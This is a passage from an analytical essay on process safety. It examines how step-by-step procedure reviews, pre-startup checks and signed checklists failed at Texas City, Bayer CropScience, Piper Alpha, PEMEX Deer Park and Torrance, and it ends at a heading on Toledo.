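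| Fill to a 50% reading | Less: the operator puts in too little. | Flow to the furnace stops and its tubes overheat. | Low-level alarm, low-flow alarm and trip on the furnace | No, but it explains why crews overfill |
| Keep level control in automatic | Skip: the operator leaves the valve in manual and shut. | The valve does not open as the level rises. | Level reading, both high-level alarms, operator's attention | Yes |
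| Open the outlet to storage | Skip: the outlet stays shut. | Feed enters and nothing leaves. | The same, plus the outlet flow reading | Yes |
| Open the outlet to storage | Less: the operator opens it too late. | The tower fills. Hot liquid leaving at last warms the incoming feed, and the contents swell. | The same | Yes |
| Light the furnace | Out of sequence: the operator lights it before liquid is flowing to storage. | The liquid expands with no way out except the top. | Level reading, pressure alarm, relief valves | Yes |
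| Light the furnace | More: the operator heats too fast. | Pressure rises and the liquid swells. | Heating limit of 50°F an hour, pressure alarm, relief valves | Partly: a team might expect only vapour to escape |

Five of the seven entries lead directly to an overfilled tower. One of these is "skip" applied to opening the outlet, so a team could find the danger using the two questions instead of the full set of guide words, if it followed the consequence through to the end.

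The team could have used simple arithmetic to work out how long operators had to notice that the tower was overfilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) gives the tower's inside diameter as 12.5 feet, so each foot of height holds about 920 gallons. That morning the feed came in at 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. With the outlet shut, the level would rise about 38 feet an hour and go from the top of the gauge to the top of the tower in a little over four hours, or sooner if the furnace was heating the liquid. The tower held about 13 feet of liquid when the feed restarted at 9:51. At 38 feet an hour, it would have held 67 feet by 11:16, which matches the CSB's reconstruction.

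When operators opened the outlet late, the hot raffinate leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The contents expanded, and the level kept rising even after more liquid was leaving than entering. An operator who noticed the mistake and opened the outlet could therefore make the tower overflow sooner. A team that considered only "skip" would probably record "open the outlet" as the remedy and never examine the effect of opening it when the tower is hot and nearly full.

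The low-level entry would have been useful to the team, even though it does not reveal the overfill. Operators ran the tower too full because they feared losing the level, which they knew would shut down the furnace and might damage it. A team that asked why someone would fill past 50% could have learned the reason from any experienced operator on the unit.

Three of the listed safeguards, the level reading, the 72% alarm and the automatic control, relied on the same transmitter, so a single fault could disable all three or give all three a false level. The 78% switch and the sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, were independent of the transmitter, but someone had to go and look at the glass. During the startup, the transmitter misread, the switch failed and the glass was too dirty to use. The team could not have known about these failures from the procedure, but it could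 have noticed that three safeguards depended on one transmitter.

Automatic control might have kept the tower from overfilling despite the faulty transmitter. The false reading fell from 97% to 78% as the tower filled, but stayed above the 50% set point. A controller acting on that reading would have kept opening the outlet to lower the level.

No safeguard against overfilling stopped the feed automatically. The CSB reproduces a ranking by the Center for Chemical Process Safety that puts procedures last in reliability, behind active devices such as automatic shutdowns and passive measures such as keeping less hazardous material on site. The CSB adds that several independent active safeguards may be needed where overfilling could have severe consequences.

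The relief valves were designed mainly to release vapour, and they discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum and stack together held 22,800 gallons, about a seventh of the tower's 154,800. Comparing those two figures would have been enough to question whether the relief system could cope with a tower full of liquid. A team might not have made the comparison if it had looked no further than the fact that relief valves are active devices.

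### What the refinery's own studies contained

The 1993 HAZOP team considered overfilling and listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard, but did not work out what would happen if those instruments failed. According to the CSB, neither that study nor the updates in 1998 and 2003 identified that an overfilled tower could push liquid through the relief valves into the blowdown drum.

The three studies also missed rapid heating and blocked outlets as causes of high pressure. Nobody evaluated whether the drum could hold a large release of liquid. The teams listed a steam-driven pump and a high-level alarm as protection against overflow from the drum and recommended nothing further. The CSB considers these two safeguards insufficient.

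Bridges and Marshall blame the choice of method, which is part of the explanation, since the HAZOP concentrated on the equipment in continuous operation. The studies were also weak by the standards of that method. In an equipment HAZOP, the team asks about "no flow" in every line, which ordinarily covers a blocked outlet. If a tower's outlet blocks in normal running and the feed continues, the tower fills up. A careful equipment HAZOP could therefore have found the overfill without anyone looking at the startup procedure.

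The teams could also have drawn on an earlier accident. In February 1994, operators overfilled another tower in the same unit, a 115-foot one, and its relief valves released a large cloud of flammable vapour through the same stack. The 1998 team did not address this accident, although a HAZOP update is an obvious occasion to do so. The unit's documents also gave no upper safe limit for the level in the 170-foot tower, so a step-review team applying "more" to the filling step would have had to work out the limit itself.

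The separate review of the relief system is more troubling because the reviewers did consider the accident that happened. They concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. Yet the refinery did not classify those instruments as safety-critical. The CSB links this to a history of ineffective maintenance, and it found no record of work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion.

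These two decisions contradict each other. If a transmitter and its alarm are the only reason to rule out a tower full of flammable liquid, they are critical almost by definition. A reviewer can expose the contradiction by writing "prevented only by the alarm" instead of "not credible because of the alarm". The new wording prompts the reviewer to ask who tests the alarm, when they last tested it and what happens if it fails.

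Industry guidance was little help to the reviewers. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief systems covered 16 possible causes of excess pressure but not overfilling a vessel with liquid, so reviewers who worked down the list would have missed it. The Texas City reviewers did consider overfilling, which makes their reason for dismissing it more important.

### Would a step review have found the level switch?

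Bridges and Marshall write that if the refinery had analysed the startup using what-if and the two questions, the team "would have likely identified" the 78% switch as a critical safety device. They add that the team might also have recommended moving the switch higher up the tower and connecting it so that it shut off the feed.

According to Bridges and Marshall, the equipment HAZOP team decided the switch was not critical because instruments on neighbouring units would reveal a level problem and an operator would see the level in the sight glass on rounds twice a shift. Neither argument works well during startup, when operators expect readings on neighbouring units to swing and crews routinely fill past the switch. But Bridges and Marshall give no source for the team's reasoning, and Bridges's firm sells the kind of review they say would have worked.

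A step-review team would plausibly have found the deviation, since so many entries in the table lead to it. Teams using the method have found comparable dangers elsewhere. Bridges and Bridges describe a 2019 review at an ethylene plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia, where operators had to adjust settings by hand to heat a reactor by no more than 1°C every five minutes. The team found no adequate protection against a runaway reaction if operators heated the reactor too fast, and recommended automatic safeguards.

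At the same plant, operators had to pressurise two refrigeration systems with vapour before letting in liquid refrigerant. If they let the liquid in too early, one system could cool to −89°C, and its carbon steel could turn brittle below −29°C. The team recommended automatic valves that would keep the liquid out until several instruments confirmed the pressure. Step-by-step reviews can therefore lead to automatic protection of the kind the Texas City tower lacked. But the firm that led the review chose these successes, so they don't show how often a similar team misses something.

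Recognising that the switch was in the wrong place would have been harder, because its alarm level of 78% was comfortably above the written target of 50%. Only someone who knew that crews often filled to 99% or more would have realised that the switch would be in alarm during an ordinary startup. Connecting it to the feed at its existing height would have stopped those startups and given the crew a strong reason to bypass it. To make a useful recommendation, the team therefore needed an operator to tell them that crews did not follow the written level, or someone to check the computer records, which showed this.

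Under Bridges and Marshall's rule, the team should not have started reviewing this procedure until the refinery had written an accurate version. It did not match what crews did in most startups, and it had no instructions for stopping partway and resuming on the next shift, as happened on 23 March. Correcting the procedure might have done more good than reviewing it, because the writers would have had to ask why crews ran the tower so full and how full it could safely be.

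The relief review is direct evidence against the word "likely", because its reviewers considered the same tower and the same event and were reassured by the level instruments. A step-review team would have had the same instruments to enter under "safeguards", and could have either concluded that they were critical or just written them down and gone on to the next action. The guide words lead the team to the deviation but do not help it judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

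The refinery would also have had to act on the recommendation. The 1993 HAZOP produced an action to check the sizes of the unit's relief valves. An engineer closed it the next year, mistakenly believing that a contractor's study had covered all the relief pipework, but it had left out the line from this tower. The 2003 study produced another action to review the relief valves, due on 31 March 2005. Nobody had completed it when the explosion happened eight days before that date.

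The review would have prevented the accident only if an operator described what crews really did, the team followed the overfill through to the drum, the team judged the existing safeguards inadequate, and the refinery installed something better before March 2005. If each of these had a four-in-five chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The four-in-five figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a method that usually works at each stage can still fail more often than not. A good step review would probably have found the deviation, but there is much less support for saying that it would have led to a working switch in the right place.

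### Steps that begin with "check"

Bridges and Marshall advise teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "ensure", "check", "verify" or "inspect", because these steps will appear anyway as safeguards against mistakes in other steps. A HAZOP team treats a relief valve the same way, listing it wherever it protects against high pressure rather than examining it as a step in the process. Leaving the checks out of the analysis saves time and keeps the team's attention on actions that change the state of the plant.

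The advice works when one check protects against one mistake. For example, a procedure may tell an operator to check that a heater's firebox is free of gas before lighting the burner. When the team discusses what could happen if the operator lights the burner too early, it can decide whether that check is enough. Analysing the check separately would only repeat the discussion.

Bridges and Marshall exempt steps whose omission means the "loss of one level of safeguard", but this advice works badly when several safeguards depend on the same check. The Texas City procedure required a test of all alarms and instruments before startup, and a supervisor signed off on it although technicians had not finished. A review team following the advice would have skipped that step, even though omitting the test could leave faults in every level instrument undetected. The team would then have credited the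 level reading, the 72% alarm and the 78% switch against one deviation after another, each time assuming they worked.

The comparison with a relief valve also has a limit. A plant is supposed to inspect its relief valves on a schedule and record the results, but a check in a procedure is usually one person's action on the day, and the only record may be their initials.

A team can keep most of the time saving by asking which safeguards depend on each check, and whether anyone would find out before the next step if the operator skipped it. If several safeguards depend on a check and nobody would find out, the team should analyse that check like any other action. "Skip" would then have a serious consequence of its own, and the team might recommend a hold point, where work stops until someone has verified the result.

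### The chance of at least one mistake

One reason to assume that mistakes will happen is their estimated frequency. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of a mistake in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100. They say fatigue, lack of practice and hurry, which are common in non-routine work, can raise it to 1 in 10 per task, where a task is one to ten detailed steps. The higher figure comes from an earlier paper that Bridges co-wrote, and it is better treated as a rough guide than as a measurement of any particular crew.

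If each task has the same chance *p* of an error and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing *n* tasks without error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 tasks, this is 18% when *p* is 1 in 100 and 88% when *p* is 1 in 10.

| Number of tasks | At least one error, 1 in 100 per task | At least one error, 1 in 10 per task | Two or more errors, 1 in 100 per task | Two or more errors, 1 in 10 per task |
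|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 2% | 61% |

Most single errors do no harm, because someone notices or a safeguard works. Serious accidents usually need more than one thing to go wrong, so the last two columns matter more. Over 20 tasks, a tenfold rise in the error rate makes at least one error about five times as likely, but two or more errors about 36 times as likely. Bridges and Marshall say that fatigue from many extra hours in the two weeks before a restart can multiply error rates by 10 or 20. The Texas City operators had been scheduled for 12-hour shifts on consecutive days since 21 February, more than four weeks before the startup.

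Errors in real tasks are not independent, because an operator's fatigue lasts the whole shift and one misunderstood instruction can spoil several steps. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes both error-free startups and startups with many errors more common than the formula predicts.

Clustering also weakens checks. If two people check independently and each misses a closed outlet one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if the second person relies on the first one's initials, or both read the same faulty gauge, the chance that both miss it stays close to one in ten. A team that enters them as separate safeguards would overstate the protection almost tenfold.

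## Checking the starting state and the safeguards before the first step

A step review examines what operators do, but the safety of each step also depends on the state of the plant when they begin. For example, starting a pump can cause an accident if a fitter has taken out a valve, even when the crew follows a sound procedure without mistakes. Because the guide words apply to actions, they do not prompt the review team to check whether the plant is in the state the procedure assumes.

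A mistake about the starting state can also affect many steps. An operator who skips a step usually gets one thing wrong, but a faulty level gauge misleads the crew at every step that relies on it. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about five conditions before the first step. One of them concerns interlocks, which automatically block an action until set requirements are met.

| Condition | Usual paperwork | Check at the plant |
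|---|---|---|
| Isolations | Isolation list and permit | Trace the pipe from the locked valve to the place of work, and confirm there that it is empty. |
| Instruments and alarms | Calibration record, initialled checklist | Compare the reading with an independent measurement. Raise the real level or pressure until the alarm sounds. |
| Interlocks | Log of approved bypasses | List the active bypasses directly from the control system. |
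| Unfinished work | Closed job orders and permits | Walk the whole line and look for missing or disconnected parts. |
| People nearby | Ticked box on a permit or checklist | Walk the area just before the start and see who is there. |

### Known faults at Texas City

The Texas City refinery's own policy went further than OSHA's rule and required a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) after every turnaround. A technical team had to confirm that alarms and equipment worked and that technicians had tested and calibrated the instruments. Senior managers then had to authorise the startup. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, none of this happened before the March 2005 startup, because the process safety coordinator for that area did not know when the policy applied.

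The policy was still a draft marked "For Comment", although the refinery had followed it for two years. A review is easy to miss if it depends on one person knowing about it. If the refinery had refused to send feed to the unit without a signed PSSR, forgetting the review would have delayed the startup, and somebody would have asked why.

A PSSR team could have learned of several faults just by asking the operators, who had reported during the turnaround that the tower's level transmitter was inaccurate and its sight glass was too dirty to read. The sight glass had been useless for several years. Crews could not repair either instrument while the unit was running because the valves isolating them from the tower leaked.

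The crews replaced those valves during the turnaround, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter and postponed the job until after the startup. The delay made some sense as maintenance planning, since technicians could presumably do the work while the unit ran once the isolation valves were sound, but it was a poor decision for the startup, when operators would depend heavily on that transmitter.

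A valve for venting gas from the tower system was also faulty. Operators tried to move it from the control room on 26 February and 22 March, and colleagues outside saw that it did not move. They told a frontline supervisor, who wrote no work order and signed off the step confirming that all control valves worked. The fault did not directly contribute to the overfilling, but under BP's procedures the unit should not have started with it.

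On 22 March, technicians began testing the critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time, and then initialled the tests as complete. A trainee initialled two more steps, for adequate staffing and for correcting unsafe conditions, because his supervisor told him to. The signatures hid the faults because people signed for checks that had not been completed, in one case knowing that the equipment did not work.

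Cleaning the sight glass and comparing the visible level with the transmitter's reading as liquid entered the tower would have exposed the transmitter's error. Technicians also needed the glass to calibrate the transmitter properly. Overnight the transmitter read 99%, or about 9 feet, when the level was actually 13.3 feet, a difference of roughly 4,000 gallons. Comparing the reading with the amount of feed pumped in might also have raised doubts, although some of that feed went into other equipment.

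The overnight filling also happened to test the separate alarm switch at 78%. The 72% alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., and the 78% alarm should have sounded as the level rose past its switch. It did not sound because the switch's parts were worn and misaligned, and nobody noticed. An operator who knew to expect two alarms could have stopped at that point, several hours before the day shift resumed the startup.

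A technician can honestly sign off a check and still miss a broken instrument if the test is poor. The blowdown drum, which received the discharge from the relief valves, had a high-level alarm that technicians often tested by moving its float with a rod. This showed that the alarm sounded when the float moved, but not that liquid would lift the float. The float was damaged, and the alarm failed on the day of the explosion. Raising the liquid level around the float would have been a better test. The CSB believes that a working alarm might have led some people to evacuate, though it would not have prevented the release.

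### Bypassed interlocks at Bayer CropScience

The Bayer explosion in Institute, West Virginia, followed a long outage to replace the control system and a vessel called the residue treater. The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, the insecticide the unit made, by heating it in solvent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl, so that the methomyl would decompose steadily as it entered. In a cold vessel it would accumulate and could later decompose all at once.

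Interlocks were supposed to block the feed until the solvent was circulating and hot enough. Board operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and computer programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August 2008, an operator began feeding methomyl into a nearly empty, unheated vessel.

At 6:14 p.m. the contents were still at 60–65°C, far below the 135°C needed for controlled decomposition. The temperature then began to climb, and the vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. For more than 14 hours, the crew could have discovered that the startup had begun from the wrong state by checking the vessel's temperature.

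The crew had reason to think that the residue treater did not matter yet, because operators had found no crystals in the centrifuge that collected methomyl and concluded that the unit had not made any. But the methomyl could also have stayed dissolved, in which case far more than usual was flowing toward the residue treater. Laboratory samples had already shown that this was happening. They contained up to 4% methomyl, against a limit of 0.5%, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not review the results.

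Before opening the feed valve, someone needed to read the vessel's level and temperature, look at the latest samples and use the control system to list the active bypasses. The standard pre-startup safety review (PSSR), which Bayer had not applied, could have made these checks a condition of the restart.

The paperwork failed differently here than at Texas City. The crew's operating procedure had a blank approval record, and every page had a watermark reading "draft in review" with a date nine months old. The missing signatures correctly showed that nobody had approved the procedure, but the startup could go ahead without them.

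The process hazard analysis (PHA) had also discussed the importance of sampling the residue treater's feed to make sure it did not contain too much methomyl. But the procedure did not require this sample, and the pipework had no point for taking one. The designers had assumed that sampling further upstream would be enough. A reviewer who took the PHA to the unit and asked to see the sample point would have quickly found that there was none.

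The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that Bayer validate all the assumptions in its process hazard analyses (PHAs) and specifically examine the deliberate bypassing of safeguards. The CSB's *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* summarises a separate recommendation to make sure that operating procedures covered every operating mode, including startup. A review team that counts an interlock as a safeguard should therefore ask operators whether they ever start the unit with the interlock bypassed.

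### Two permits on one pump at Piper Alpha

On Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, the assumed starting state was wrong because maintenance work was unfinished. On 6 July 1988, a day crew removed the relief valve from the pipework of a pump that handled condensate, a flammable liquid. They closed the opening with a blind flange, a plate bolted over the end of the pipe, and did not put the valve back before their shift ended. The work on the valve and a planned overhaul of the pump had separate permits.

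That night the other condensate pump stopped, and operators wanted to restart the first one. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, concluded that they knew about the overhaul but not about the missing relief valve. When they tried to start the pump, condensate probably leaked from the blind flange and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. The inquiry had to infer much of this sequence because many of the people involved had died and most of the platform had been destroyed.

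The overhaul permit could be correct about the pump and still leave the operators unaware of the work on the relief valve, because only someone who had both permits could see the danger. Anyone who followed the pipework from the pump to its relief valve would have found the blind flange. A single lock on the pump's power supply, with a key for each job, would also have forced the operators to ask the valve crew before restarting the pump.

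### The wrong pipe at PEMEX Deer Park

On 10 October 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, set out to remove blinds, metal plates that block a pipe at a bolted joint. They were supposed to open pipes that operators had already emptied and isolated, but they opened the wrong pipe. More than 27,000 pounds of toxic hydrogen sulfide escaped, killing two people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) describes two identical sets of equipment, one shut down for maintenance and the other running. Where the accident happened, their pipes were five feet apart and unlabeled. The permit covered 15 blinds on the idle equipment. For the first 13, an operator had opened drains, checked pressure gauges and tested the air in front of the crew. He had not done this for the last two, which were on pipes that had carried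 hydrogen sulfide, because he expected to be there when the crew opened them.

The crew had trouble telling which joint to open. The drawing was a rough sketch that showed one of the two remaining blinds, number 407, on a pipe connected to nothing. Operators could not easily reach that blind, so they had hung its identification tag on a railing above, where the workers did not see it. The correct joint also had a cross and circle drawn on it, but crews did not erase these marks after a job, so many other joints had them too.

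The workers looked instead for unlocked red locking devices. They had been working in a neighbouring unit during its turnaround, where crews fitted these devices wherever they installed a blind. One was on the running pipe, so they began unbolting the pipe. They also believed they were still working within the turnaround, where all the equipment was empty. PEMEX had told their foreman otherwise, but this did not reach them.

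An operator could have exposed the mistake by going to the joint with the crew, tracing the pipe back to its locked valve and confirming that the pipe was empty. The signed permit did not help, because it authorised work on blind 407 without showing which joint that was. PEMEX already had a better rule for cutting pipes. An operator and the cutting crew had to sign and date orange tape at the exact place of the cut, but the rule did not cover opening joints.

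Since the accident, PEMEX has required the operator and the worker doing the job to sign a tag hung on the blind. Any worker who takes over must sign it too. A signature on the equipment is stronger evidence than one on a permit, because the signers have to go there and can see whether they mean the same joint.

The CSB's account of an accident at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, in May 2025 shows that a tag alone is not enough. The permit correctly named the rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure, that two workers were to replace. But operators had emptied the pipe around a different, identical disc and put the tag there. The workers followed the permit and opened a pipe full of liquid chlorine, releasing about 8,000 pounds. At PEMEX, by contrast, the operators had prepared the right pipe, but the crew opened another. If the operators and the crew had met at the equipment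 before the work, they would probably have caught the mistake in either case.

### People within reach of the accident

At Texas City, three contractor crews were still working inside the unit when the startup began. One was waiting to install a gasket, another was removing asbestos and the third was painting. People from all three were injured. Other people were in trailers that BP had placed next to the unit for work on neighbouring equipment. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, most of the people killed or injured did not need to be near the unit during the startup.

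The neglected pre-startup safety review (PSSR) included a signature confirming that non-essential people had left this unit and its neighbours. A vehicle idling on a nearby road where a traffic map prohibited parking probably ignited the vapour. Walking around the unit just before feed went in would have revealed the crews, the occupied trailers and the parked vehicles, and the signature would have been useful only if someone had done this first.

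PEMEX did have a review of how one job might endanger another, and its box on the permit was ticked. But nobody completed the separate form that the review's procedure required for describing any conflict. An operator told CSB investigators that the box "probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". The maintenance procedure included a warning that a large leak could drift into neighbouring units.

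The second person to die was working about 250 feet downwind, in the unit undergoing turnaround, without an escape respirator. A reviewer standing at the joint could have checked the wind and seen that the other unit was full of contractors. PEMEX could then have postponed the work or moved people out of the way.

### Do more checks bring more empty signatures?

Texas City already had a checklist, and a supervisor signed it without doing the checks. A longer one might simply have given him more to initial. To see when a signature is informative, let *f* be the share of items on a checklist that are false, and *s* the share of those false items that someone signs anyway. If people sign every true item, the chance that a signed item is false is

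*fs* ÷ (*fs* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose one checklist item in ten is false. If the crew signs every item, one signed item in ten is also false, so the reviewer learns nothing from the signatures. If they sign all the true items but only half of the false ones, about 5% of the signed items are false, and if they sign only a tenth of the false ones, about 1% are. A longer checklist can therefore make the check less reliable if the crew has no extra time and starts signing without looking.

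A reviewer can get some idea of *s* from old checklists. A plant with ageing equipment should have plenty of items that somebody refused to sign. If every item on every past checklist has initials, people are probably signing regardless of the plant's condition.

Asking for a measurement instead of initials also helps. If the Texas City form had required the sight-glass level next to the transmitter reading, nobody could have completed it honestly, because the glass was unreadable. People can invent numbers too, so a reviewer should compare a few of them with the control system's records.

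Another remedy is independent verification, in which a second person checks the condition without relying on the first. The PEMEX report cites evidence from surgery that this works. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended that surgeons mark the surgical site consistently and that staff confirm the patient, procedure and site in the operating room. At organisations that adopted its methods, the number of cases with identifiable risks of wrong-site surgery fell by 46% in scheduling, 63% in preparation areas and 51% in operating rooms.

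These large reductions were in risks such as inconsistent marking, not in operations on the wrong part of the body. The organisations also adopted several changes together, so the effect of a second check alone is unknown. Counting actual errors would be difficult because so few are reported. Hospitals voluntarily reported 463 wrong-site and similar errors to the Joint Commission from 2010 to 2013, but the national rate may have been as high as 50 a week, or more than 10,000 over the four years. At that rate, hospitals reported fewer than one in 20.

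The CSB also cites the US telephone service that sends utility companies to mark buried pipes and cables before someone digs. People who call it have a 99% chance of avoiding an accident, but the CSB gives no figure for people who dig without calling. The CSB concludes that marking standards in the two fields "have reduced" misidentification, which is plausible, but these numbers are not enough to show it. A better argument for verification at a chemical plant is that a joint visit to the equipment would have revealed the specific mistake at both PEMEX and Olin.

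Evidence on hold points also comes mainly from accidents. The PEMEX permit contained the words "Ops present for each break", meaning an operator should be present whenever the crew opened a pipe. The foreman thought this applied only to the first opening that morning, and believed the operators had given him permission to continue. The operator said he had told the foreman to call someone before opening the hydrogen sulfide pipes.

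The CSB argues that a separate permit for the last two blinds would have worked much like a clear hold point. PEMEX's rules already required separate permits for jobs with different hazards. A separate permit would have made the crew wait for an operator to come and issue it, whereas the single permit allowed them to continue unless someone remembered to fetch one. This is a good reason to make stopping the default, but it does not show how often hold points work, because investigators study those that failed and rarely hear about those that worked.

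Hold points take time, so a plant should reserve them for checks on which several safeguards depend. They should also come early enough for faults to be repaired before startup. At Texas City, technicians were still testing alarms on the day the startup began, so a failed test would have delayed it. The supervisor who stopped the tests could also sign them off. A hold point several days earlier, which only someone outside the startup crew could release, would have left time to repair the transmitter and given that person less reason to overlook the fault.

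## When the work departs from the written procedure

A step review examines the written steps, and a pre-startup check confirms the conditions those steps assume. Both lose much of their value if the crew then does something else. Over the years, a habit may replace the written steps. People may change the plan partway through a job because something has broken or is running late. Sometimes a crew has to improvise because nobody wrote steps for its situation.

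### Nineteen startups at Texas City

The Texas City refinery's control system recorded what crews did each time they started the raffinate unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the records of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion.

| Written procedure | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Fill the tower to a 50% reading. | The level went above the gauge's range in 15 startups, and stayed out of range for more than an hour in eight. |
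| Keep the level control in automatic. | Operators often used manual until the level settled. |
| Keep the pressure below the alarm at 32 pounds per square inch. | The pressure exceeded the alarm in 14 startups, and rose quickly to more than 40 pounds in nine. |
| No instructions for large swings in level. | The level swung widely about three times per startup on average. |

Only one of the 19 startups kept both the level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. The level went off the top of the gauge in 15 startups and the pressure exceeded its alarm limit in 14, so at least 11 startups had both problems. A team reviewing the written procedure would have been reviewing an operation that crews rarely performed.

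Operators kept extra liquid in the tower and controlled the outlet by hand to protect the furnace from a low level. Over the 19 startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five hours below its low-level alarm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that operators knew the risks of a low level but not those of a high one.

The 18 earlier startups had all ended without an explosion, but that was weak evidence that the habit was safe. Even if each startup had carried a 15% chance of an explosion, a run of 18 without one would still happen about one time in 20.

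The records also show that in two startups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure exceeded the relief valves' settings and probably sent vapour to the blowdown drum. Nobody investigated either of these warnings. Engineers and supervisors told investigators that they had not known about the departures from the procedure, although managers had access to the data.

### Steps marked "N/A" and a halt nobody had planned

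The refinery's policy required a management of change review before anyone modified a startup procedure or deliberately ran equipment outside its safe limits. But managers let operators and supervisors write "N/A" beside any step and continue by another method without that review.

Crews sometimes mark a step "N/A" correctly, for instance when it concerns a pump that is out of service. But they may also do so because they prefer to do the job differently, and a reviewer reading old checklists can't tell which unless the crew wrote down a reason. Meanwhile, managers certified the procedure every year as up to date and complete, although engineers had lowered the tower's relief valve settings from 70 to about 40 pounds per square inch and nobody had updated the text.

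Management-of-change reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended an additional control-room operator for startups and shutdowns, but management did not apply this to the raffinate section. On 23 March 2005, one operator was starting up that section while also running three units. BP estimated that running the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady conditions.

The written procedure also had no steps for stopping halfway and letting another crew resume. The night crew filled the tower and stopped, and the operator who filled it did not speak to the day operator who took over. The logbook entry read "ISOM: Packed raff with raff", meaning the crew had filled the raffinate section with raffinate. It did not include the level, the valve positions or the steps already completed.

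The day crew then misunderstood where the products should go. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the control-room operator believed he had been told to keep heavy raffinate out of storage because the tanks were full. The lead operator believed he had said that only the light raffinate needed rerouting. They had spoken by phone and radio, and nobody had written the routing down. The misunderstanding left the tower's outlet shut. At a meeting that morning, the shift director had understood that the raffinate section would not start that day.

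A planned halt needs its own steps, because the next crew starts with the unit in the condition the first crew left it. The first crew should bring the unit to a specified level with specified valves open or shut, and the second should confirm both before continuing. If the first crew has to stop at a different point, a reviewer should treat the remaining work as a new operation.

### An approved exception, reused at Torrance

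At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, managers could approve a formal departure from the safety rules, called a "Variance", after engineers had analysed it. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how the refinery used a three-year-old Variance.

The accident happened in a unit that makes gasoline by breaking up heavy oil over a powdered catalyst. The catalyst circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator supplied with air. On 11 February 2015, the expander, a machine driven by exhaust gas from the regenerator, began vibrating more than usual. Cleaning its blades helped for only a few days. On 16 February the vibration reached a set limit, and the control system put the unit into a standby state that ExxonMobil called "Safe Park". Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air. One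 was a plug of catalyst on top of a closed valve below the reactor, and the other was steam, which kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the distillation column connected to it.

Exhaust gas left the unit through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates and makes sparks in normal operation. The precipitator stayed on during standby.

Managers wanted to open the expander without shutting down the whole unit. The site's rules normally required metal blinds on both sides, but installing one on the inlet pipe would have required major work. In 2012 managers had approved a Variance for the same job, and that job had gone well. One manager now took that Variance to five others individually for approval. They held no meeting, and nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

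| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst plug on the closed valve | Formed | Did not form |
| Pressure in the distillation column | About half the 2015 pressure | About 8.5 pounds per square inch |
| Steam to the reactor's inlet pipe during the work | About 6,500 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Minimum steam flow in the Variance | 2,000 pounds an hour | 2,000 pounds an hour |
| Result | No hydrocarbons reached the exhaust system | Explosion |

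In 2015 the catalyst plug was missing because six years of abrasion had worn a hole of about 16 square inches in the valve. A leaking heat exchanger had also raised the pressure in the column, so the steam had more to hold back. The crew used slightly more steam than in 2012, so a reviewer who compared only the steam flows would have thought the second job safer.

The engineers who wrote the Variance in 2012 had discussed needing both the catalyst and the steam, but the document specified a closed valve and did not mention catalyst on top of it. In 2015 the valve was closed as required, but there was no catalyst barrier above it. Nobody had calculated, in 2012 or later, whether 2,000 pounds of steam an hour was enough.

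On the morning of 18 February, workers found steam escaping from the joint where they were supposed to fit a blind, which showed that the valve was leaking. A manager's meeting notes contain the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued. Supervisors had the steam reduced so that workers could reach the joint, and the reactor pressure fell below the column's. An operator asked whether the minimum steam flow should be much higher, and his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

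At 8:07 a.m. a supervisor's personal gas monitor detected hydrogen sulfide, a sign that hydrocarbons were leaking. At about 8:40 several more monitors went off and operators began evacuating the unit. They also increased the steam, but too late to prevent the precipitator from exploding at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries they suffered while fleeing, and a large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

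The CSB gives four main reasons why ExxonMobil did not shut the unit down after finding the leak. Restarting from standby was faster than restarting from cold. ExxonMobil believed that a full shutdown could introduce greater hazards. Nobody had analysed the danger of relying on steam alone. And no procedure required a shutdown when a barrier was missing. The refinery had procedures for entering and leaving standby, but none for operating safely in it.

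The plan can also change more than once before a job. In April 2010, the crew at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico was preparing to seal the well temporarily when it blew out, killing 11 people. BP's engineers had revised the planned steps several times in the preceding days, and the US presidential commission on the disaster found no sign that the changes had gone through a formal review. The plan at Macondo was new, while the one at Torrance was an old plan reused under new conditions, but in both cases nobody had formally examined what the steps could do to the equipment in its condition that day.

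### Improvising at Toledo

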